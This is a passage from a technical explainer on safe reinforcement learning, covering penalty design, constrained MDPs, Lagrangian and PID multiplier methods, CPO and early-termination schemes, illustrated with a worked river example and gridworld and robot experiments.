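The agent can adjust the penalty while learning instead of calculating it. In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) have the agent record the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state. Whenever it makes an unsafe transition, it uses the difference between them as the penalty. The rule works with any reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates state values, because it changes only the rewards the agent learns from. It also adds no settings to tune.

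Basing the penalty on the spread of values makes some sense, because the spread is a rough measure of how much the agent could gain or lose in this environment, which D and the range of rewards also measure in the formula. In a longer task, the penalty can also grow over time, because each penalty lowers the values of states near the danger, which widens the spread and makes the next penalty larger.

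But the rule doesn't guarantee a large enough penalty. Suppose the agent at the river has accurate estimates. The start has a value of 9 and a finished episode has a value of 0, so the rule sets the penalty at 9. This lowers the value of the bridge only to 8.1, so the agent keeps crossing it. The threshold at this river is 30 because the probability of a fall is small, and the spread of values doesn't account for that probability. The 2024 version of the work describes the practical method as an estimate of the lower bound on the Minmax penalty, and a penalty at the lower bound may well be too small.

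The evidence that learning the penalty works is experimental. Nangue Tasse and colleagues test their version of Q-learning in a gridworld where the agent starts next to a patch of lava and has to reach a goal without touching it. They vary the noise in the agent's movements through a slip probability. Without noise, a fairly small penalty is enough for the agent to avoid the lava and still earn a high return. As the noise increases, the agent learns a larger penalty and switches from a short route past the lava to a longer, safer one around it. Its failure rate still rises, because a slip in the first few steps can put it in the lava whichever route it has chosen.

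More noise raises the threshold in the gridworld, whereas a greater chance of falling lowers it at the river. This is probably because only the bridge becomes more dangerous at the river, which makes it less attractive even without a penalty, while noise in the gridworld affects every route. The safe route there takes longer and is no longer entirely safe, so the agent gains less by choosing it and will do so only if the penalty is larger. They also report safer policies than those learned by constraint-based methods on the harder navigation tasks of Safety Gym.

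### When the penalty is too large

Massiani and colleagues prove that penalties above the threshold do no harm, but their proof concerns optimal policies, and an agent in training doesn't have one yet. They warn that an arbitrarily large penalty may lead to poor exploration or numerical problems, and they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

One reason is that a larger penalty makes the agent's value estimates noisier. In the river example, suppose the designer accepts the danger of the bridge and sets the penalty at 20, below the threshold of 30. The bridge is then worth 7, so the agent should take it. But if the agent estimates this value from its first ten crossings, two falls bring the average down to 4, and it will switch to the road. The chance of two or more falls in ten crossings is 26 percent. With no penalty, it would take at least five falls to mislead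 the agent, and the chance of that is about 0.2 percent. Once the agent has given up the bridge, it collects no further data that could correct its mistake.

In the lava gridworld, the 2023 experiments compared penalties from 0 to 5 and recorded how often the trained agent failed and how many steps it needed to settle on a policy. Agents trained with small penalties ran into the lava and ended their episodes early. Those trained with large penalties were safe but took longer to learn, and the automatically learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. Because the plots show normalised values, they show the direction of the trade-off but not how many extra steps a given increase in the penalty adds. The range is also narrow compared with what researchers use elsewhere.

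*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its own method with two ordinary agents that lose either 1 or 1,000 points for each step that takes them outside the safe set. The gap between these values suggests that designers have little guidance when they choose a penalty by hand. For a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, the penalised agents started with a policy that could already follow a flight path. The paper says this was done to avoid poor initial exploration, so the comparison doesn't show how well an agent would learn from scratch to fly and avoid the penalty.

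Mani and colleagues tested an agent without such a head start in the Island Navigation grid world. The agent sees an image of the whole grid and receives a positive reward only at the goal and a negative reward in the water. With a single map, the agent could memorise a sequence of moves, so the researchers made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and chose one at random for each episode.

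One agent used the standard DQN algorithm, and another also received its distance from the nearest water, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. Both explored widely at first, but the agent without the distance was soon moving back and forth between two or three cells near its start until time ran out. It avoided the water but did not reach the goal consistently, and its average return stayed low. The other agent explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

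Their estimates of action values help to explain this. The agent with the distance learned low values for cells one step from the water and high values for cells three steps away, while the agent without it learned low values everywhere. Its network evidently failed to separate the dangerous cells from the safe ones, so the penalties it received at the shore also lowered its estimates for cells inland. Once the estimates were low for every move, the agent had little incentive to go far enough to find the goal, and without the reward there, nothing raised the estimates again.

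Mani and colleagues attribute the agent's caution to primacy bias, the lasting influence of early experience on what a network learns later. An agent that explores at random will usually fall into the water many times before it first reaches the goal, so its early experience consists largely of penalties. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it directly. It changes the information the agent receives but not the penalty, so it can't show whether a smaller penalty, or one introduced later in training, would have prevented the problem. It does show that a penalty that paralyses an agent can be workable if the agent is told its distance from the danger. Designers can rarely supply that distance in a real task, so Mani and colleagues train a steps-to-cost model to estimate it from the agent's experience.

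## Unsafe states as states that carry a cost

A penalty puts harm and reward on one scale, so someone has to find the exchange rate between them. A constrained MDP keeps the two apart, with a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a) and a limit d on the total cost. The standard formulation, which Kushwaha and colleagues take from Eitan Altman's 1999 work, is

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J(π) is the expected discounted return of the policy π and J_c(π) is its expected discounted sum of costs. A task can also have several costs, each with its own limit.

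Suppose the designer at the river gives a fall a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, and sets the limit at 0.05. The expected cost is then the probability of falling. If the agent takes the bridge with probability x, its expected cost is 0.1x and its expected return is 9x + 6(1 − x), or 6 + 3x. The return grows with x, so the agent should take the bridge as often as the limit allows, which gives the half-and-half policy mentioned earlier and an expected return of 7.5. Of the two deterministic policies, only the road meets the limit, and its return is 6. A risk threshold of 0.05 therefore forces the agent onto the road only if the agent must make the same choice in every episode.

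The limit applies to the average over episodes. Whenever the agent takes the bridge, its chance of falling is still 10 percent, a risk that stricter kinds of constraint would not allow.

### The problem as a linear program

With two routes, a line of algebra is enough. For a larger MDP with known transition probabilities, one can solve for the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

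x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. The sum of x(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs is (1 − γ) J(π), and the same holds for the cost. Both are linear in x, so the whole problem becomes a linear program:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to

- Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d
- Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′) for every state s
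- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair

Here ρ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in s. The second condition is a balance, because the agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere else. Dividing x(s, a) by its sum over all actions in s gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s.

Kushwaha and colleagues omit the factor 1 − γ from the limit, as does *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of course notes on dynamic programming, although both include it in the occupancy measure. With γ = 0.99, a program written that way would permit 100 times the intended cost.

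An episode at the river lasts one step, so x can be the expected number of visits. *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013) shows that the linear program also works without discounting, under some technical conditions. For the river, the program maximises 9x_bridge + 6x_road subject to x_bridge + x_road = 1 and 0.1x_bridge ≤ 0.05, with neither variable negative. The solution is x_bridge = x_road = 0.5.

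### How much an optimal policy has to randomise

If a linear program has an optimal solution, at least one is at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Without a cost limit, every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy, as *Linear Programming Methods* proves, so an ordinary MDP always has an optimal deterministic policy. A cost limit cuts through the region and creates new corners, where the policy chooses randomly between actions. In the river example, the region is a line from "always bridge" to "always road", and the limit cuts it in the middle.

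At a corner, a linear program has no more nonzero variables than rows, and this one has a row for each state and each cost limit. With n states, all of them visited, and M limits, the policy therefore uses at most n + M state-action pairs. It needs n of them to have one action in each state, which leaves at most M extra actions for mixing across all states.

Feinberg and Shwartz (1996), in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming*, prove this for a much wider class of MDPs, including those with a countably infinite number of states. If at least one policy meets all M constraints, some optimal stationary policy (one that doesn't change over time) uses at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. With one constraint, the agent therefore has to randomise in at most one state, between two actions. Kushwaha and colleagues associate randomised policies with multiple constraints, but one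 constraint is enough, as in the river example.

An agent that keeps returning to a state where it randomises may have to randomise infinitely often. Feinberg and Shwartz also prove that some optimal policy stops randomising after some step. This policy also needs at most M extra actions for randomising, but its choices depend on the time as well as the state, which can add up to M more actions.

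### The Lagrange multiplier as a penalty

The usual alternative to the linear program is to move the constraint into the objective, with a weight λ ≥ 0 called the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary MDP problem with reward r − λc, so the multiplier acts as a penalty per unit of cost. At the river,

L = 6 + 3x − λ(0.1x − 0.05) = 6 + 0.05λ + (3 − 0.1λ)x

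If λ is below 30, the bracket in front of x is positive, so the agent does best with x = 1, and L is 9 − 0.05λ. If λ is above 30, it does best with x = 0, and L is 6 + 0.05λ. The optimal multiplier minimizes this maximum, so it is λ = 30, where L = 7.5. This equals the best return under the constraint, so there is no gap between the two problems.

The multiplier equals the penalty at which the bridge and the road are equally good, because an agent that maximises r − λc has no reason to mix the routes unless it is indifferent between them. At that penalty every mix of the two routes is equally good, so no fixed penalty makes the half-and-half policy the only optimal one.

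For any limit d between 0 and 0.1, the best return is 6 + 30d, so each additional percentage point of tolerated risk raises it by 0.3. The multiplier is this rate of increase, 30. The agent should take the bridge 20 percent of the time when the limit is 0.02 and 80 percent of the time when it is 0.08, but the multiplier is 30 in both cases. An agent given only the penalty therefore can't determine which policy the designer wants.

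Larger problems have the same difficulty. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proves that every optimal policy of a constrained problem also maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. In the paper's example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. It can stay in a region but not at the base. The agent has two possible moves at every step, and choosing between them with a fair coin toss solves the task.

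A designer might instead offer a reward of 1 for each step at the base and adjustable rewards for the two regions. If both adjustable rewards are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If one is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in that region forever. The right policy is optimal only when both equal 1, and then every other policy is optimal too.

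### How agents learn from the cost signal

A learning agent doesn't have the transition probabilities needed to write down the linear program. Most methods instead repeatedly collect experience, estimate future reward and cost, improve the policy, and adjust the multiplier.

For the estimates, the agent trains a second value function, or cost critic, alongside the usual one. After each step it moves its estimate of the cost to come towards the cost just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action:

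Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the reward and cost critics separate because the multiplier λ may change quickly. A single critic trained on r − λc would be out of date after every change.

Cost critics tend to underestimate cost. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, attribute this to an agent seeking the action with the lowest estimated cost when it is over its limit. Suppose two actions both have a true expected cost of 0.1, and each estimate is independently off by 0.05, up or down with equal probability. The lower of the two estimates averages 0.075. Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates of two well-known methods with the average cost over 1,000 episodes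 and found consistent underestimates in several environments. They correct the bias by storing unsafe states that the agent has visited and adding an extra cost near them.

To improve the policy, the agent compares actions by A_r(s, a) − λA_c(s, a). Each A is an advantage, the amount by which an action's expected reward or cost exceeds the policy's average in that state. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this requires only small changes to the code of an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, which limits how far each update moves the policy. PPO with these changes is called PPO-Lagrangian.

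Finally, the agent compares its measured cost with the limit and updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d))

These methods are called primal-dual because they update the policy (the primal variable) and the multiplier (the dual variable) together. In the river example with α = 20, an agent that always finds the best route for the current multiplier starts at λ = 0 and takes the bridge. The cost of 0.1 exceeds the limit by 0.05, so each update raises the multiplier by 1. The agent keeps taking the bridge for about thirty updates, at twice the permitted risk. Once λ reaches 30, the agent alternates between the routes, because a round on the road lowers the multiplier by 1 and a round on the bridge raises it again. Neither route alone is the optimal policy, but from then on the agent takes the bridge half the time on average.

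The limit determines whether this happens. An appendix to *ReLOAD* (2023) argues informally that limits near the lowest or highest possible cost rarely cause oscillation, because either the cost or the reward dominates. At the river, the multiplier can never fall if the limit is 0, so the agent stays on the road once it has switched. If the limit is above 0.1, the multiplier stays at 0 and the agent stays on the bridge. The agent alternates only for limits in between, where a constrained MDP is most useful.

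A policy that learns by small gradient steps also reacts late to changes in the multipliers. In the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the multiplier for one region passed its switching point at about iteration 382,000 of a primal-dual run, but the policy did not switch until about iteration 390,000. During that delay, the multiplier kept growing and the agent kept neglecting the region. Someone who stops such a run at an arbitrary moment gets one of the extreme policies, not the mixture.

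Averaging all the policies from the run would require storing thousands of neural networks, which is impractical. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead train a single policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier after training. They prove that the agent then meets its constraints in the long run with probability 1, and that its average reward is close to the best possible. The proof assumes that some policy can meet every constraint by a margin.

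### Damping the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues explain the oscillation in terms of control theory. The plain update adds up past errors, which engineers call integral control. The multiplier keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast. It peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, which makes the agent overcautious. The multiplier then falls until the cost exceeds the limit again.

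Their remedy is a PID controller, which combines proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The proportional term Δ is the present excess, J_c − d, so the multiplier drops as soon as the cost does. The integral term I is the running sum of these excesses, kept from going below zero. It is still needed to remove small violations that would otherwise persist. The derivative term ∂ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost has fallen, and it lets the multiplier rise before the cost reaches the limit. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the plain method.

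On the Safety Gym benchmark, the plain method produced oscillation or overshoot in most environments. Adding the proportional term largely removed both in a task where a four-legged robot has to press buttons, at cost limits from 50 to 200. A faster integral update also removed the oscillation, but it made the multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. The proportional term kept the multiplier fairly steady, so the agent could keep learning the task.

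### The trust-region step

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, apply the limit to every update instead of waiting for a multiplier to catch up. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for the next policy only within a trust region, a set of policies close to the present one. Ideally it would measure the cost of each candidate before choosing, but that would mean running them all. It therefore predicts the cost from data that the present policy πₖ has already collected:

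J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

The expectation is over the states πₖ visits and the actions the candidate would take in them. CPO picks the candidate with the highest expected reward advantage among those that satisfy this condition and differ from πₖ by at most δ. It measures this difference by the KL divergence, which compares the action probabilities of two policies.

In the river example, such a step can end at the half-and-half policy. If the agent takes the bridge 45 percent of the time, the step can raise this to 50 percent but no further, because the limit restricts the step.

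In longer tasks, the new policy visits different states from the old one, so the prediction can be wrong. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. The guarantee can be very weak. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140, while the discounted cost of an agent that incurs a cost of 1 at every step forever is only 100.

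The practical algorithm approximates further by treating the reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters. It recomputes the multiplier from scratch at each update and shortens the step if the predicted cost is still too high. If no permitted step meets the limit, it updates the parameters only to reduce the cost. In most tests, Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost of each step, equal to the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state soon.

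"Constrained Policy Optimization" tested CPO on simulated agents that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay within a narrower safe area, and on a task of collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the constrained cost close to the limit, while a primal-dual method with the same trust region often over- or undercorrected. With a four-legged robot, the primal-dual method roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose faster than the method could adjust the multiplier that penalizes it. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 in the simplest tasks prevented violations but could greatly reduce the return.

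Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as the more complex CPO, or better, in a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym.

Much recent work refines these older methods. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents PPO-Lagrangian as a common baseline. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) combines a PID-controlled multiplier with a cost critic. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID rule with a controller that also estimates and offsets disturbances. This controller includes the plain and PID updates as special cases, and the paper tests it only in simulation.

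Other work changes what the multiplier depends on or how it responds. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a motion-planning method for self-driving cars, learns a separate multiplier for each state, which is zero where the constraint has no effect. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note that the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so the exact best response to a fixed policy sets the multiplier to either zero or its maximum. They use a different objective for the multiplier to avoid this, and report that their method met the average cost budget in all six test settings. Other methods build on CPO, such as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

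### Whether safety needs a separate cost

Achiam and colleagues argue that designers often find it easier to state a reward and a limit than to produce the right behaviour through the reward alone. For comparison, they trained the four-legged robot in the circle task with fixed penalties. The robot maximised its reward but incurred enormous costs when the penalty coefficient was 1, and it avoided costs but never learned to earn any reward when the coefficient was 5. A value between the two may work, but a designer would have to retrain the robot to test each guess.

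A limit also remains valid after changes that would make a penalty wrong. The critical penalty at the river depends on the rewards and the chance of falling, but a designer who accepts a 5 percent risk of falling can keep the same limit when either changes. If all rewards grow tenfold, the best policy still takes the bridge half the time. If the chance of falling turns out to be 0.2 instead of 0.1, the best policy takes the bridge a quarter of the time.

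The algorithm still has to find the exchange rate. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the rewards grow by some factor, the controller's settings must grow by the same factor for learning to proceed as before. They largely solve this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the reward gradient, after which learning was nearly identical with rewards 10 times larger or smaller. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which also updates the multiplier after training, still needs an upper bound on it for each environment. The bound is the largest tested value up to which the agent keeps more than 75 percent of its unpenalised return, and it ranges from 1 in a small navigation task to 30 in two of the others.

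Nangue Tasse and colleagues, who proposed the Minmax penalty, would rather improve the reward than add a separate cost signal and a new learning objective. In the 2023 version of *ROSARL*, they argue that a cost function can be as hard to design as a reward function, and that constrained methods may still allow too many violations because researchers typically set generous limits. To support their preference for a single reward, they cite the reward hypothesis from Sutton and Barto's textbook, which holds that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal.

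How hard the cost function is to design depends on the task. A function that assigns 1 to unsafe states and 0 to the rest contains no more information than a list of unsafe states, which the Minmax method also needs. Design is much harder when harms differ in severity. A designer who wants a single cost to cover both scraped bumpers and head-on crashes has to decide how many scrapes equal a crash, which is the same kind of judgement as setting a penalty. Giving each harm its own cost and limit avoids this comparison, but the designer has to justify several limits.

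The river example with a 5 percent limit is a problem for the reward hypothesis. The expected return is linear in x whatever rewards the designer assigns to the two routes and their outcomes, so no choice of rewards makes x = 0.5 the only optimum. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the limit doesn't express a real goal. Someone who thinks a fall is as bad as losing 20 points of reward should always take the bridge, and someone who thinks it is as bad as losing 40 should always take the road, so neither has a reason to choose at random.

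This reply works for a designer who has decided how bad a fall is, but not for one who has to meet a cap set by a regulator. It is also less convincing for the monitoring task of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, where the agent's goal is to divide its time between regions. They solve that task with ordinary reinforcement learning, but only by adding the multiplier to the state, which gives the agent a record of which region it has neglected.

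Nangue Tasse and colleagues aim instead to minimize the probability of an unsafe ending. They consider only deterministic policies and never need a mixture. In their Safety Gym experiments, they gave the constrained methods a cost limit of 0, which worked best of the limits they tried. Their agents were safer than the constrained ones in those tests, but a limit of 0 removes the main advantage of a constrained MDP, which is that the designer can allow a level of risk that a penalty can't express.

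A limit of 0 can also be impossible to meet. In the small MDP of Lee and colleagues, even the least risky policy fails 59 percent of the time. A primal-dual agent would exceed its limit at every update, so its multiplier would grow without bound. Once the multiplier passed about 4.3, the agent would always head away from the failure state, just as it would with a fixed penalty of that size.

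## Whether a violation should end the episode

A designer who marks unsafe states with a cost must also decide whether entering one ends the episode, as it does at a sink state, or lets the agent continue and perhaps incur more costs. If the episode ends, a limit on cost and a limit on risk can be the same constraint.

### When expected cost equals risk

Geibel and Wysotzki prove this by adding to the MDP a state, η, that the agent can never leave. The agent moves to η one step after reaching an error state or a harmless terminal state. The move has a cost of 1 from an error state, and every other transition has a cost of 0.

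Let W be the total cost of an episode that starts in state s. If the agent reaches an error state, it pays the cost exactly once, so W = 1. If it never reaches one, W = 0. The probability of reaching one is the risk ρ(s), so

E[W] = 1 × ρ(s) + 0 × (1 − ρ(s)) = ρ(s)

The expected undiscounted cost is therefore the risk, and a cost limit of 0.05 is the same constraint as a risk threshold of 0.05. The agent incurs the cost when it leaves an error state rather than when it enters one, so the formula also holds for episodes that start in an error state.

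The equality also follows from going through the episode step by step. With a cost of 0 or 1, the expected total cost is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of being in an unsafe state at that step. If the first violation ends the episode, an episode can't have violations at both step 3 and step 7, so these probabilities add up to the probability of any violation. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) use the equality in this form for a method that hands control to a backup policy when the estimated risk is too high. They assume that a violation ends the episode, and they treat this as a move to an absorbing state that satisfies the constraint and gives no reward. If that state violated the constraint, the agent would incur the cost forever.

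*MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) makes the same assumption and also ends episodes this way in its experiments. In one experiment, a simulated robot fails when its head hits the ground.

Geibel and Wysotzki tested how much reward an agent gives up to keep its risk low. Their gridworld has 6 × 6 cells, and the 11 cells along two adjoining edges are error states. One goal is beside them, in cell (2, 2), and the other is in the far corner, cell (6, 6). The agent slips with probability 0.21 and moves in one of the three directions it didn't choose. A goal gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. The risk must not exceed 0.13 from any starting cell.

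The policy with the lowest risk meets this threshold everywhere and has a mean value of 0.442. From cell (3, 3), it leads the agent toward the distant goal although the other is much closer. The policy with the highest value has a mean of 0.46, but its risk is above 0.13 from two cells beside the edges, (5, 2) and (2, 5). The mean value of the lowest-risk policy is therefore only about 4 percent lower.

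Geibel and Wysotzki look for a policy between these two by maximising ξV − ρ, where V is the value and ξ is its weight. They start with ξ = 0, which gives the lowest-risk policy, and raise ξ until the risk from some cell exceeds the threshold. In the gridworld, the algorithm stopped at ξ = 0.64, with a policy that still kept the risk from every cell within the threshold.

### How the equality breaks

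The gridworld uses a discount of 0.9 for the value and none for the risk. With two different discounts, ξV − ρ is no longer the return of an ordinary MDP, and the learning algorithm may oscillate between policies. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore also consider a discounted risk, in which a cost that arrives after t steps counts as γᵗ. If the value and the risk share a discount, learning converges in any finite MDP. A weight of ξ then has the same effect as a penalty of 1/ξ for an error state, which is about 1.6 at ξ = 0.64.

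The discounted risk can be far below the true risk. At a discount of 0.9, a certain failure 50 steps away counts as 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. One 20 steps away counts as about 0.12, which is still below the gridworld's threshold of 0.13. Geibel and Wysotzki suggest keeping both estimates, so that the agent learns from the discounted risk but the algorithm compares the true risk with the threshold. In the gridworld, this gave the same policy as before.

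The danger is smaller if the limit applies at every state the agent visits, not only at the start, because a failure counts for more as the agent gets closer to it. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses such a limit, set at 0.1. With γ = 0.9, a failure that is certain to happen breaks this limit once it is 21 steps away. That is early enough for a racing car that needs 20 steps to avoid an obstacle, but too late for one that needs 30. With γ = 0.99, the failure breaks the limit once it is 229 steps away.

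For failures that are likely but not certain, Zhang and colleagues prove a bound. If the limit δ is at most εγᵀ, the expected cost at any single step within the next T steps is at most ε, because a larger expected cost at one of those steps would exceed the limit by itself, even after discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 0.1, the chance of being in an unsafe state is at most about 11 percent after 10 steps and 27 percent after 100.

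The equality also fails if the episode continues after a violation, because every step in an unsafe state then adds to the cost. Suppose one policy enters a hazard in 1 episode out of 10 and stays there for 100 steps, while another enters a hazard in every episode but leaves after 5 steps. The first has a risk of 0.1 and an expected cost of 10, and the second has a risk of 1 and an expected cost of 5. The second policy is therefore preferable to a designer who limits cost, but not to one who limits risk.

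The better measure depends on the harm. Zhang and colleagues think a limit on total cost suits energy consumption or the overuse of resources, where every step adds to the harm. For accidents and damage, they want a constraint that holds at each step.

An undiscounted cost of 0 or 1 per step still gives some information about risk when the episode continues after a violation. Every episode with a violation has a total cost of at least 1, so the risk can't be higher than the expected cost. Limiting the expected cost to 0.1 keeps the risk to 10 percent or less. A limit of 1 or more puts no bound on the risk.

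A designer who wants to limit risk can also end the episode artificially. Geibel and Wysotzki do this for a tank that feeds a distillation column. The controller has to keep the outflow close to a set rate, while the level and concentrations in the tank stay within given ranges with a required probability. The tank keeps working after a brief violation, but the learning program ends the episode at the first one because later violations don't change the probability that at least one occurs.

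Ending the episode at a violation adds no incentive to fail that the constraint didn't already create. All rewards in this task are zero or negative, so the controller can do no better than the value of 0 it gets when the episode ends. Geibel and Wysotzki argue that it could earn the same 0 if the episode continued, because after the first violation it could ignore the ranges and hold the outflow at exactly the set rate. Only the limit on risk deters the controller from failing.

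### What stopping saves and what it loses

*Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives a general way to solve constrained problems by ending episodes artificially. The method adds up the cost during an episode, and once the total exceeds the limit, the agent moves to a sink state and receives a termination reward, rₑ. The result is an ordinary, unconstrained MDP, provided that the state includes the running total.

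Suppose the MDP ends the episode with a final reward rₑ when the policy breaks the limit. If rₑ is low enough, the best policy for this MDP is provably also the best for the constrained problem. A policy that stays within the limit earns the same return in both. A policy that breaks the limit earns only the rewards up to that point plus rₑ, which the designer can set low enough that breaking the limit is never worthwhile.

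The proof covers only deterministic environments, and the result doesn't hold for the river. Under a limit of 0.05, the best policy for the river mixes the two routes, and no termination reward or other fixed penalty can make a mixture the only optimum. A low termination reward keeps the agent within the limit in every episode, whereas the constrained problem requires this only on average.

Stopping early can save a lot of experience. Sun and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. For deterministic tasks in which the violation consists of entering one of a set of unsafe states, they show that early termination can reduce the worst-case regret by a factor of at least

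|S| / (|S| − |S꜀| + 1)

where |S| is the number of states and |S꜀| the number of unsafe ones. If 11 of 36 states are unsafe, as in Geibel and Wysotzki's gridworld but without the slipping, the factor is 36/26, or about 1.4. This comes only from not having to explore the unsafe states, and shorter episodes save further steps.

Sun and colleagues tested early termination on three simulated robots, a hopper, a walker and a humanoid. They removed the bonus for staying upright because it would have made returns with and without early termination hard to compare. Both algorithms they tried failed to learn to move the robots unless a fall ended the episode. Sun and colleagues call the rule against falling a loose constraint, because a robot that runs as fast as possible will avoid falling anyway. Lava between an agent and its goal is a tight constraint, because it changes which route is best.

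Ending the episode at a violation limits how much of the environment the agent sees. In a maze with lava, an agent that moves at random and starts over whenever it touches the lava spends its time in a small region around the start. Sun and colleagues call this limited state visitation. To help the agent generalise from limited experience, they add a recurrent network that summarises the agent's most recent steps. The network helped greatly when every episode started from the centre of the map. In the easier version of the maze, their agent succeeded in 10 runs out of 10, compared with 4 for CPO and 3 for PPO-Lagrangian. In the harder version, it succeeded in 8, compared with 0 and 1. These scores don't isolate the effect of early termination, because the agents also differ in their learning algorithms and networks.

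An agent whose training episodes always end at a violation never learns how to recover from one. Sun and colleagues see no need for this, since an ideal policy never violates a constraint. That is reasonable in a deterministic maze, but a deployed robot may be pushed into an unsafe state that its policy would have avoided, and it will have had no training in what to do next.

Another drawback of stopping is the reset. Resetting a simulator takes almost no effort, but Thananjeyan and colleagues describe a robot that learns to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, someone has to wipe up the milk and put a new carton in place, and the robot can't collect any experience until then. Continuing the episode wouldn't help, because the robot can't put the milk back, but it would help a robot that has briefly exceeded a speed limit and only needs to slow down.

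Whether a violation ends the episode also changes the agent's incentives. In the maze of Sun and colleagues, each step away from the goal carries a penalty of 0.1 and an episode lasts 32 steps. If entering the lava ends the episode, an agent can avoid a loss of about 3 by running straight into it. If the episode continues, entering the lava doesn't reduce the loss, but an agent already in the lava has little reason to leave quickly unless each further step there also carries a penalty.

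### Endings that depend on the size of the violation

In *CaT* (short for "constraints as terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) end the episode after a violation with probability δ, which is higher for larger violations. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues trained their lunar robot with this kind of termination.

The program multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, which gives their expected value if the episode ends with probability δ. It therefore doesn't have to draw a random number or reset the robot. The robot carries on in the simulator, so it can learn to recover. Rewards must not be negative, because shrinking a negative reward would increase the robot's total reward.

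For each constraint i, let vᵢ be the size of the violation, which is 0 if the robot meets the constraint, and let mᵢ be a running average of the largest violations in recent data. Then

δ = max over i of pᵢ × min(vᵢ / mᵢ, 1)

where pᵢ is the highest probability of ending that constraint i can cause. Suppose a motor exceeds its torque limit by 0.5 newton metres, the recent maximum is 2, and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06, and the robot loses about 6 percent of its future reward. If the violation lasts for ten steps, it loses almost half. As the robot improves, mᵢ shrinks, so a violation that once counted as small comes to count as large.

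Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for knee or body collisions and for hard foot impacts, so the worst violations end all future reward, as a sink state would. For the other constraints, pᵢ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, which leaves the robot some room to explore at first.

They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk on flat ground under more than 60 constraints. Their method earned an average reward of 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5 percent of the time. N-P3O, a more complex constrained method, earned 593.2 and exceeded the limit 8 percent of the time. A version in which any violation ended all future reward, modelled on the approach of Sun and colleagues, earned 0, as did a version that kept the graded formula but set every pᵢ to 1.

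Chane-Sane and colleagues think this is probably because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it receives no reward to learn from. Their version of early termination had no recurrent network, so the experiment doesn't test the full method of Sun and colleagues. It does suggest that ending the episode at the first violation is practical only if an untrained agent can go for a while without one, which is possible in a maze but not for a robot with dozens of joint limits.

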